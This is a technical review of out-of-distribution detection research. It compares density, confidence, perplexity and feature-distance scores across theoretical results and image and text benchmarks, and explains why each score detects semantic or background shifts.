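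They also construct an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, a few are white and even fewer are a single shade of dark grey. The black pixels vary in shade while the white ones are nearly all the same, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones as anomalies.

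Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no change of coordinates can turn a density of zero into a positive one. If the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a photograph of a house number, its true density perfectly separates such photographs from CIFAR-10 images in any coordinates. Zhang et al. therefore attribute the failures of image models to estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. That is correct, but the true density of a house number would still be so small that only an extreme transformation could raise it above that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

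### When a worse density model detects better

Li and colleagues use the same two Gaussians as an example in which a perfect density model is not the best detector. The ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x) is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags the largest values of x. The true ID density depends only on the distance from 0, so it is the same at −2 and 2, although the ratio is 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. Used as a score, the true density has an AUROC of 85.5%.

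Li and colleagues consider every model of the form N(μ,1). As μ moves left, away from the OOD data, the model fits the ID data worse, but its ranking gets closer to the ratio's. The AUROC is already 91.9% at μ = −1, and it approaches its maximum of 92.1% as μ goes to minus infinity and the model's divergence from the true distribution grows without limit.

Moving μ to the left helps only because the OOD data lie on the right. If they were equally likely to come from N(2,1) or N(−2,1), the extreme model would score 92.1% on one and 7.9% on the other, averaging 50%. The true density would score 85.5% on both, and no detector could do better on the mixture. So a better density model is not always a better detector, but someone who doesn't know where the OOD data lie has no reason to prefer a worse model.

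The same conflict occurs in real models. Li and colleagues improved detection of ImageNet-OOD by degrading a Gaussian model of ImageNet features. They also trained normalizing flows of various sizes on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The flows with the worst fit were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the fit improved.

Nobody knows the true density in those experiments, so a perfect model might still have done best. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath avoided this problem by treating a pretrained Glow model as the true ID distribution. They drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow model on them. The smaller model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, compared with 3.45 for the true density. But it was better at separating such samples from photographs of faces, with an AUROC of 98% versus 96%.

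### No detector works on every OOD distribution

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that every detector, even one that knows the true ID density, does no better than chance on some OOD distributions. They assume only that different inputs can receive the same score.

The proof constructs such a distribution by grouping the inputs by score and moving probability between inputs within each group, leaving each group's total unchanged. The new distribution of inputs has exactly the same distribution of scores as the original, so any threshold flags the same share of ID and OOD inputs, and the AUROC is 50%.

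For example, suppose the ID data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, with the same variance in every direction. Its density depends only on distance from the origin. A likelihood score therefore can't detect OOD inputs that have the same distribution of distances but all lie on one diagonal line, even though the ID data form a round cloud.

A different score, such as one that flags points close to the diagonal, could detect them easily. Under the theorem, every detector fails on some OOD distribution, but that distribution can differ between detectors. No detector is therefore guaranteed to work on all OOD data, and nobody can rank detectors without specifying which OOD data matter. The theorem leaves open how often such distributions occur in practice and whether a detector could work perfectly on a specified kind of OOD data.

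### When an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask what an algorithm can achieve if it trains only on labelled ID data. The algorithm has to assign ID inputs to their classes and OOD inputs to an extra class. They call detection learnable for a set of possible ID and OOD distributions if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best classifier available to it as the training set grows. A single bound on the gap between the two has to hold for every pair of distributions in the set.

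OOD detection is not learnable if the ID and OOD distributions can be any distributions. The main difficulty is that the two can overlap. Suppose an input has the same density under both. A detector that weights both kinds of error equally should flag the input if most inputs are OOD and accept it if most are ID. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so the detector can't learn from them which case applies.

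Even when ID and OOD data don't overlap, detection can be impossible to learn. If OOD data can lie anywhere outside the ID data, fully connected networks can learn detection only when the number of possible inputs is finite. There are finitely many CIFAR-sized images, about 10^7398. But with a single training class, the network would have to be able to represent almost every way of dividing those images into ID and OOD, which no practical network can do.

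The results are more encouraging for far OOD data. If OOD inputs always keep a minimum distance from ID inputs, all inputs lie in a bounded region, and the ID classes are learnable, then a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough training data. This is because every ID input eventually has a training example close by and no OOD input does. Raw images may require far more data than anyone could collect. Fang and colleagues leave open when near OOD data, which may overlap with ID data, can be detected.

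Their definition is demanding because the same error bound must hold for every pair of distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers non-uniform learnability instead, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement.

### Training with example outliers

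If the missing quantity is p(x|OOD), a natural remedy is to supply examples of OOD data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to a classifier's training loss:

E_ID[−log p(y|x)] + λ E_outliers[−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x)].

The first term rewards correct labels on ID inputs. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when the classifier gives each of the K classes the same probability on an outlier. The outliers come from a large, varied collection that excludes the test data. The score is still softmax confidence.

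Training with varied web images as outliers raised average AUROC over several unseen OOD sets from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For a film review classifier, training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised it from 61.6% to 89.3%. A house number classifier trained with natural images as outliers could also detect emojis as OOD. But images distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

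A similar method adds an "other" class for the outliers. A classifier of cats and dogs can then assign an unfamiliar input to that class instead of spreading probability between cat and dog.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* works out what these methods estimate under ideal training. The probability of the added class is P(OOD|x), where "OOD" means the chosen outliers. Outlier exposure gives the same mixture of trained and uniform predictions that Liu and colleagues derived for the worst case. Here, though, the weight on the trained prediction, P(ID|x), comes from comparing the in-distribution data with particular outliers. Both methods therefore estimate the density ratio that Li and colleagues ask for, but with the training outliers in place of the real OOD data. A likelihood score also estimates this ratio, with uniform noise in place of the real OOD data.

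Softmax confidence after outlier exposure also reflects label uncertainty. With an added class for outliers, a designer can use P(ID|x) alone or multiply it by the largest class probability given that the input is ID. Suppose a blurred pet has P(ID|x) = 0.9 and a largest class probability of 0.5, while an unfamiliar animal has 0.5 and 0.95. The unfamiliar animal seems more likely to be OOD under P(ID|x) alone, but the pet does under the product, which is 0.45 for the pet and 0.475 for the other animal. Ranking by P(ID|x) is best if the training outliers match the real OOD data, but the product relies less on that match.

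*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared these scores on CIFAR-10, using the varied photographs in OpenImages as outliers. The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD images the detector accepts.

| Method | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 47.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 9.6% | 0.5% | 54.1% | 95.1% |
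| Added class, P(ID\|x) alone | 2.4% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 95.2% |
| Added class, product | 7.5% | 6.3% | 55.2% | 95.2% |

All three methods detect house numbers and faces far better than the ordinary classifier, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is nearly the same. On CIFAR-100, which is near OOD data, two of them improve only slightly and P(ID|x) alone does worse than the ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, P(ID|x) alone accepts 93.9% of the OOD images, barely better than chance.

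Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the in-distribution (ID) classes and cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the ID classes. Such a classifier learns only what separates its ID classes from the outliers it has seen, so it may place an unfamiliar rodent on the porcupine side of the boundary.

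They also tested outlier exposure by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from other object categories. Detection improved on most of the semantic shifts they tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural images. They tested background shift with photographs of the same classes from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or fog. Accuracy on these images was more than 10% lower than after ordinary training. This may be because the outliers also differ from CIFAR-10 in style, so a network may learn to treat any unusual style as a sign of an outlier.

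Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, unlike in the table above, so this drop seems to depend on the training setup. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* did not test background shift in these experiments, and a model with good accuracy on familiar images could still lose accuracy when the background shifts.

### What detectors can reasonably assume

Defenders of OOD detection can accept the density-ratio argument and still deny that it makes the scores useless. Any classifier assumes that future inputs will resemble its training data, and a detector likewise needs an assumption about OOD data. That assumption doesn't have to cover every conceivable distribution. A hospital needs to detect inputs such as scans of the wrong body part and diseases absent from training, but it doesn't need protection from inputs that lie on a diagonal line through its training data.

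Hendrycks and colleagues make a version of this reply. They concede that modelling the full data distribution is difficult, but argue that a network can learn useful cues from varied outliers and apply them to new kinds. Their results support this, since the test sets were not among the training outliers. Training on outliers can also improve a classifier's features. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, one CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with the ordinary loss but shared its encoder with a network that separated ID images from outliers. When its softmax confidence was used as the score, 29% of OOD images were accepted as ID on average, compared with 53% for a classifier trained alone. Sharing the encoder made almost no difference for CIFAR-100, so the benefit is not reliable.

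The disagreement is partly about how much anyone can know in advance about the OOD inputs a system will receive. Li and colleagues themselves call an "anything else" class the most natural remedy, provided that its examples represent those inputs. A hospital may be able to collect such examples, but they consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars because each unfamiliar scene differs from the last. A broad collection of outliers may still be the best available guess for cars, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that it will help least with scenes that closely resemble the training data.

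## Which parts of the input each score responds to

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He show that, under simple assumptions, a background shift changes an input's density but not its label probabilities, so a score computed only from those probabilities cannot detect the shift.

### Why the background cancels

Let s stand for the semantic features of an input and b for its background features. In a film review, s would include words of praise, and b would include the word "movie" and the length of the review. The derivation assumes that b has the same distribution in every class, and that s and b are independent within each class. The density of an input in class y is then

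p(x|y) = p(s|y) p(b),

and Bayes' theorem gives

p(y|x) = p(s|y) p(b) p(y) / [p(s) p(b)] = p(s|y) p(y) / p(s).

The background cancels because p(b) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. In the density of the input, nothing cancels:

log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b).

If a classifier has learned the true label probabilities, its output and any uncertainty score computed from it are the same for every background b. Such a score cannot detect a shift in the background alone, whereas the likelihood score can because it contains log p(b). But log p(b) also varies among ordinary inputs, and this variation can hide a change in log p(s).

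Suppose two classes are equally common. One semantic feature, s, has a mean of +2 in the first class and −2 in the second, and 160 background features have a mean of 0 in both. All features are Gaussian with a variance of 1. The log-odds of the first class are 4s, so an input with s = 2 has log-odds of 8.

| Input | Softmax confidence | Change in log density |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2, all background features at 0 | 0.9997 | – |
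| One background feature moved from 0 to 6 | 0.9997 | −18 nats |
| Semantic feature moved from 2 to 0 | 0.5 | −1.3 nats |

Moving one background feature to 6 lowers the log density by 6²/2, or 18 nats. Moving the semantic feature to 0 puts the input exactly between the classes but lowers the log density by only 1.3 nats, a factor of 3.7 in density. Each of the 160 background features adds ½ to the variance of the log density across ordinary inputs, for a total of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.9 nats. The 18-nat drop is therefore about two standard deviations, while the 1.3-nat drop is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

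The same pattern holds for whole distributions. If the OOD inputs come from a new class whose semantic feature is centred at 0, the AUROC is 85.5% for confidence and about 51% for the true density. If they come from the familiar classes but have one background feature centred at 6, the AUROC is 50% for confidence and about 90% for the density. A better generative model would not change these figures, because they already use the true density.

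Confidence works this well only when the new class falls between the familiar ones. At s = 6, beyond the familiar classes, confidence would be even closer to 1 than at s = 2, while the log density would be 8 nats lower.

Arora and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 200 features, also using the true distributions. They produced semantic shifts by varying how many of 40 semantic features the OOD data shared with the training data. Confidence generally detected these shifts better than density, although both were nearly perfect once the shift was large enough. When they shifted the background features instead, confidence did not improve as the shift grew.

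### Fourteen pairs of text collections

For real text, Arora and colleagues compared two models of similar size. The uncertainty score was the softmax confidence of RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder with 110 million parameters that they fine-tuned as a classifier. The likelihood score came from GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on the same training texts without labels. They measured its perplexity,

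PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1/20, and a high perplexity marks a text as suspicious. Averaging over tokens matters because a long text has a low total likelihood simply by being long. With long film reviews as training data, the total log-likelihood had an AUROC near zero on short ones.

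The next table gives the AUROC for all 14 pairs. SST-2 contains short film reviews, IMDB contains long ones, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The last column gives the change in the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points, from the training collection to the OOD one.

| Training data | OOD data | Shift | Confidence | Perplexity | Accuracy |
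|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | Semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% | – |
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 66.2% | 97.9% | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | Background | 82.6% | 96.9% | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 67.1% | 77.9% | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Background | 85.9% | 98.9% | −9.3 |
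| Yelp | IMDB | Background | 61.8% | 86.6% | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 78.7% | 94.6% | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 75.6% | 96.7% | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 45.1% | 81.2% | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | Background | 55.5% | 81.4% | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 56.1% | 75.7% | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 76.5% | 68.0% | −8.3 |

Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except MNLI against RTE. This pair also involves some semantic change, because MNLI has three labels and RTE has two, but that can't fully explain the exception. SNLI against RTE involves the same change of labels, and perplexity did much better than confidence there. MNLI draws its sentences from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations, so a language model trained on it may give few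 texts a high perplexity. Perplexity's AUROC on SNLI was also fairly low when MNLI was the training set.

Confidence was sometimes above chance on background shifts, although the derivation predicts chance performance. Differences in accuracy may explain why. Confidence had an AUROC between 75% and 86% in the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and between 45% and 68% in the other seven. The classifier trained on RTE was more accurate on SNLI than on RTE, and also slightly more confident. Confidence therefore detected a change of source mainly when the change made the classifier less accurate. This is a weakness if the goal is to detect unfamiliar sources, but supporters of uncertainty scores want a score that responds to lost accuracy.

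These background shifts were also easy to detect. A simple classifier that used only word counts, trained on examples from both collections, separated every background pair with an AUROC of at least 96.7%. For the news topics, its AUROC was only 72.0%, lower than that of RoBERTa's confidence, which used no OOD examples.

The experiments date from 2021, and both models are tiny by current standards. Arora and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, had a much higher AUROC on IMDB against Yelp, nearly matching the language model's. They suggest that the larger encoder had learned some background features. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about current models, but p(b) cancels regardless of model size.

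Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, repeated the comparison on eight pairs, five of which came from new collections. Perplexity again did better on background shifts, with an average AUROC of 74.3% against 65.5% for confidence. Confidence again did better on semantic shifts, with 77.8% against 61.0%. Although perplexity is in principle sensitive to the background, it can fail to detect a particular background shift. Between two collections used for detecting toxic language, one of tweets and one of Wikipedia comments, its FPR95 was about 95% or 97%, depending on which collection was treated as in-distribution, slightly worse than that of confidence.

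### Challenge sets and repetition

Arora and colleagues also tested both scores on challenge sets, which researchers build to expose specific weaknesses in a classifier. The table below uses MNLI as the training data.

| Challenge set | How it differs from MNLI | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Sentences built from templates, with misleading overlap | 55.0% | 98.3% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added once | 61.7% | 42.4% |
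| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times | 51.6% | 19.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | Questions that turn on quantities | 75.8% | 27.5% |
| Antonym | One word replaced by its opposite | 55.3% | 4.5% |

HANS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, but in which one sentence does not follow from the other. For example, "the judge near the actor smiled" does not imply that the actor smiled. In ordinary training data, shared words are a good sign that one sentence follows from the other, so a classifier that has learned this shortcut gives confident wrong answers on HANS. That confidence makes the pairs hard to detect by uncertainty, but the language model's likelihood score detected them because the HANS templates produce sentences unlike those in MNLI.

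Perplexity fails on the antonym set because the second sentence nearly repeats the first. Once the model has processed "the door was open", almost every word of "the door was closed" is easy to predict. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, each with a negative log-likelihood of 4 nats, so its perplexity is e⁴, or about 55. If 20 predictable tokens follow at 0.5 nats each, the average falls to 2.25 nats and the perplexity to about 9.5. The longer text is much more ordinary by perplexity, although its total likelihood is lower. Smooth, simple images can receive high likelihoods for a related reason.

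An AUROC of 4.5% means that perplexity separates the two sets very well but in the wrong direction. A detector that also flagged unusually low perplexity would catch most of these pairs. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could add repetition to a text to exploit a detector that flags only high perplexity.

Another challenge set contained IMDB reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. With the original reviews as training data, confidence scored 63.7% and perplexity 53.5%. The word-count classifier, trained on both original and edited reviews, reached only 77.5%, its lowest result on any of the challenge sets. An edited review is still a film review with a clear opinion, so there is little reason for either score to change, although Arora and colleagues count this as a semantic shift.

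### What fine-tuning removes

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the contrast between confidence and perplexity depends more on which features the score uses than on whether it comes from a classifier or a density model. They computed the same Mahalanobis distance on features from RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier.

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
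| Mahalanobis distance, before fine-tuning | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, after fine-tuning | 72.3% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning made the distance better at detecting new classes and worse at detecting new sources. To find out why, Chen and colleagues tested how well the features could predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither property is much use for judging sentiment. As fine-tuning on the short SST-2 film reviews went on, both became harder to predict from the features, and the distance got worse at detecting the long IMDB reviews. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone would have separated the two collections.

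Averaging the confidence of five fine-tuned classifiers reduced FPR95 from 56.9% to 48.8% on semantic shifts, but only from 88.9% to 88.4% on background shifts. Ensembling does not recover background information that every classifier has discarded, so a change in background does not make their predictions disagree.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason for the loss. They model training as a compromise in which the features z should carry as little information as possible about the input x while predicting the label y well:

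L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

Here I is mutual information, L is the loss to minimise, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If every training image is an X-ray, the features that identify an image as an X-ray carry no information about the patient's disease. Keeping them raises the first term without improving the second. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove that the best z that still predicts the label contains no information about these features. The background therefore disappears from the learned features as well as from the label probabilities, where it cancelled in the derivation above.

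Real training compresses less strictly than this. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested classifiers on single-domain datasets, such as satellite images or microscope images of colon tissue. For a fine-tuned ResNet-50, the average AUROC of softmax confidence was 78.3% on held-out classes from the same domain and 87.4% on images from other domains. The images from other domains also show unfamiliar things, so the higher score may not be due to the change of domain alone. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on the same network's features, reached 94.4% on other domains. The features must therefore have kept a good deal of information about the domain, much of which did not reach the label probabilities.

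A pretrained encoder without fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. With DINOv2, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 99.6% on other domains but only 65.1% on new classes in the same domain. DINOv2 features distinguish tissue from house numbers much more easily than one kind of tissue from another.

### Contrary evidence from photographs

Experiments on ImageNet seem to contradict the derivation. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test set for semantic shift with as little background shift as possible. Many earlier test sets came from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector could succeed by responding to the source. Others contained familiar classes under another name, such as "pastry dough" when ImageNet-1K already has "dough". The new set's 31,807 images belong to 637 new classes from the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn. Yang, Zhang and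 Russakovsky checked by hand that the images were distinguishable from the familiar classes.

They then compared these images with images of ImageNet classes under three kinds of background shift. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and noise, ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. A semantic-shift detector should give higher out-of-distribution scores to photographs of new classes than to sketches of familiar ones. The table gives the probability of this ordering, averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

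| Score | Corrupted images | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

A sketch of a familiar object usually looked more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unfamiliar one by each of these scores. The difference was smallest for confidence. Scores based on distances between features responded most strongly to the background, which agrees with the evidence that features retain background information that the label probabilities lack.

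Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that energy, ViM and a score called ReAct detected renditions, such as sketches, better than new classes of photograph by a statistically significant margin, even when both were equally far from ImageNet. They controlled for distance because a sketch may be a larger change than a new class, and they measured it from each image to its nearest ImageNet image, using an encoder trained on a different collection. They do not report the same result for softmax confidence, so the evidence that classifiers react more to background than to meaning is weaker for that score, the simplest, than for the three later ones.

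Zooming in on the ostrich in one photograph affected the energy, ViM and ReAct scores more than the classifier's confidence. The classifier still identified the bird correctly, and its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%, which was higher than its confidence on 95% of the new-class images. Before the zoom, the photograph scored as more familiar than 99% of those images on energy, ViM and ReAct. Afterwards, that share fell to 84% for energy, 62% for ViM and 61% for ReAct.

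Some of this sensitivity does not come from training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested seven scores on networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained on any data, so nothing is in-distribution for them and every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROC was about 50% for images of new classes, but the scores rated blurred images as more anomalous than clean photographs and noisy images as less anomalous. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, which may change the size of a network's activations whatever its weights are.

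Softmax confidence detected mistakes better than all eight alternatives on every data set. The maximum logit, which is the largest raw output before the softmax, detected new classes slightly better than confidence (AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%) but detected mistakes less well (84.1% against 86.9%). It did better on new classes because it ranked misclassified ImageNet photographs as less suspicious, not because it ranked new-class images as more suspicious. Ranking misclassified photographs as less suspicious improves the benchmark result but makes the system less safe.

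### Why real networks break the clean split

The derivation assumes a classifier that has learned the true label probabilities, but a finite training set gives only an approximation. In the earlier example, the ideal classifier gives each of the 160 background features a weight of zero. Suppose training leaves each with a weight of 0.05 instead. Moving a single feature from 0 to 6 then changes the log-odds by only 0.3. But sketches and blur alter many features at once, and such changes can add up. If all 160 features move by one standard deviation in the unfavourable direction, the log-odds fall by 8, and the confidence of an input with s = 2 drops from 0.9997 to 0.5. A shift in the opposite direction would raise confidence without good reason.

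A change of style can also destroy evidence for the label. If a network recognises leopards partly by their spots, an outline drawing removes a semantic feature, even though a person would still call the animal a leopard. A feature that a person treats as background may therefore be semantic for the network. The same applies to shortcuts that work in the training data. In the earlier example of dogs photographed on grass, the grass depends on the label, so it does not cancel from p(y|x).

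Whether an input counts as a new class or as an unusual example of a known one also depends on how broadly the classes are defined. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat is an unusual-looking member of a known class. If it has learned what dogs look like, a cat is a new class. The training labels are consistent with both interpretations. To limit this ambiguity, they chose their new classes based on the broadest possible reading of the ImageNet labels.

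The variety of the training set may explain part of the contrast between text and images. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that a dataset as broad as ImageNet has almost no domain features in their sense, because its classes already span many domains. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an ImageNet classifier to discard style, whereas a classifier trained only on X-rays should discard the features that identify an image as an X-ray. The text classifiers were trained on narrower data, either reviews or sentence pairs.

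### Small background shifts and earlier layers

Most of the background shifts so far have been obvious to a person. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, also tested subtle ones. ImageNet-V2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and GenImage contains generated images of ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer classifier, except in the last two rows, which use other models.

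| Score | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.5% | 59.2% | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.6% | 59.4% | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| ViM | 57.9% | 56.0% | 76.3% | 87.1% |
| DiffPath (diffusion model) | 62.4% | 52.6% | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| DisCoPatch (trained on shifted examples) | 90.6% | 92.9% | 77.7% | 72.0% |

None of the 14 classifier-based scores exceeded 59% on ImageNet-V2. Three scores based on diffusion models did only a little better, at 62% to 63%, and were close to chance on GenImage. These three scores model the inputs, though they are not plain likelihoods, and models of the inputs were supposed to do well on this kind of shift.

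The earlier example shows why even a perfect density may not help. If one background feature is centred at 1 instead of 0, the average log density falls by only half a nat, and scoring by the true density gives an AUROC of about 52%. A detector designed with knowledge of which feature had moved would reach 76%. DisCoPatch has a similar advantage because it is trained on examples of shifted images. Its high scores on the two subtle shifts show that the images contain the difference.

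Labelled examples are not strictly necessary. Gabetni and colleagues' method uses known ImageNet images and an unlabelled pool in which half of the images are shifted. It starts with the pool images furthest from the known ones, gradually labels their neighbours as shifted, and then trains a classifier. Its average AUROC was 97.9% on ImageNet-V2 and GenImage. When the shift in the pool differed from the one in the test, the average fell to between 64% and 81%, depending on which shift the classifier had learned. The method can't judge the first unusual image to arrive, so it suits someone who has already collected part of a data stream and wants to know whether the stream has changed.

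This study and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) both looked for background information in earlier layers. Gabetni and colleagues compared how well each layer of a vision transformer separated ImageNet from shifted images, and found that the middle layers did best. They suggest that the early layers describe colours and edges that many datasets share, while the last layers mainly describe the class. The last layers still retained a lot of useful information, since their own method had an average AUROC of 97.0% with features from block 11, at the end of the network, compared with 98.2% with features from block 6, in the middle.

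Karmacharya and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activations using only a few active features at a time. Their score measures how closely an input's features match the average for the predicted class, averaged over the layers. In the final layer, corrupted images largely overlapped with ordinary ones, but in layers 4 and 7 they formed separate groups, roughly one for each type of corruption. Using earlier layers as well as the final one in the score raised the AUROC on every data set they tested.

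The best single layer depended on the shift. Earlier layers were best for ImageNet-C and for close-ups of textures, while the final layer was best for ImageNet-R and for the new classes in NINCO. The renditions in ImageNet-R may behave like new classes because they change shapes and textures that the classifier relies on. Gabetni and colleagues measured distances that fit this explanation. In block 6, corrupted images were further from ImageNet than renditions were, but in the last layer the renditions were further away than all but the most severe corruptions.

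Gabetni and colleagues also found that, in most layers, new classes were easier to distinguish from ImageNet than background shifts were, which seems to conflict with the results of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky. The two studies used different networks and different images of new classes, and ImageNet-OOD excludes differences in image source that would make new classes easier to distinguish. Neither result is likely to hold for every pair of data sets.

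### Choosing a score

Arora and colleagues recommend choosing a score based on the expected shift. For new classes within a familiar domain, such as an unknown request to a flight-booking system, a classifier's confidence or features fine-tuned on the known classes work best. For inputs from the wrong source, a language model's perplexity or a distance on pretrained features works better. Image models often assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, although in theory the density of raw pixels should also detect a wrong source.

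Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels may not want to detect background shift. Softmax confidence was the best of nine scores at finding errors on ImageNet and its shifted versions, and in the text experiments it changed most where accuracy fell. Arora and colleagues suggest that when the shift is mainly in the background, making the classifier work on the new data may be more useful than detecting that data.

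If both kinds of shift matter, the evidence supports using both pretrained and fine-tuned features. Chen and colleagues standardised the Mahalanobis distances computed from each set and averaged them. The average had an FPR95 of 36.9% on background shifts and 36.1% on semantic shifts, compared with 29.9% and 70.7% for the pretrained features alone and 81.0% and 33.9% for the fine-tuned features alone. On each kind of shift, the average was slightly worse than the better set of features but much better than the other.

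Yang, Kar and colleagues use the two sets in sequence. A filter based on DINOv2 features rejects images that are far from all the training images, and a detector based on the fine-tuned classifier scores the rest. When the detector used nearest-neighbour distance, adding the filter raised the average AUROC on other domains from 91.1% to 99.2% but barely changed the figure for new classes, which went from 76.1% to 75.8%. The hospital in the earlier examples could use such a filter to catch scans of the wrong body part, but it would still depend on the weaker detector for diseases absent from training.

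The filter's threshold accepts 99% of the training images, so it will wrongly reject about one familiar image in a hundred. The threshold is also sensitive to mistakes in the training set. One collection of rock photographs included a marble countertop, and outliers like this raised the threshold so much that many images from other domains passed. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced FPR95 on other domains from 52.5% to 27.9%.

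## Why generative models rate some unfamiliar images as more likely

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a density model of raw pixels can fail completely to detect images from the wrong source, even though its score depends on the background as well as the content. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.46 bits per dimension (BPD) on CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 on house numbers from SVHN, which was not in its training data. Lower BPD means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number image has about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

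### The pattern across data sets and models

A flow trained on the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST behaved the same way, with 2.96 BPD for clothing and 1.83 for MNIST digits. A flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA. A flow trained on ImageNet gave SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher likelihoods than ImageNet, although the differences were modest for the two CIFAR sets. Almost the whole distribution of SVHN scores shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images can't explain these averages. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in PixelCNN and in a variational autoencoder. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models barely changed the pattern, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

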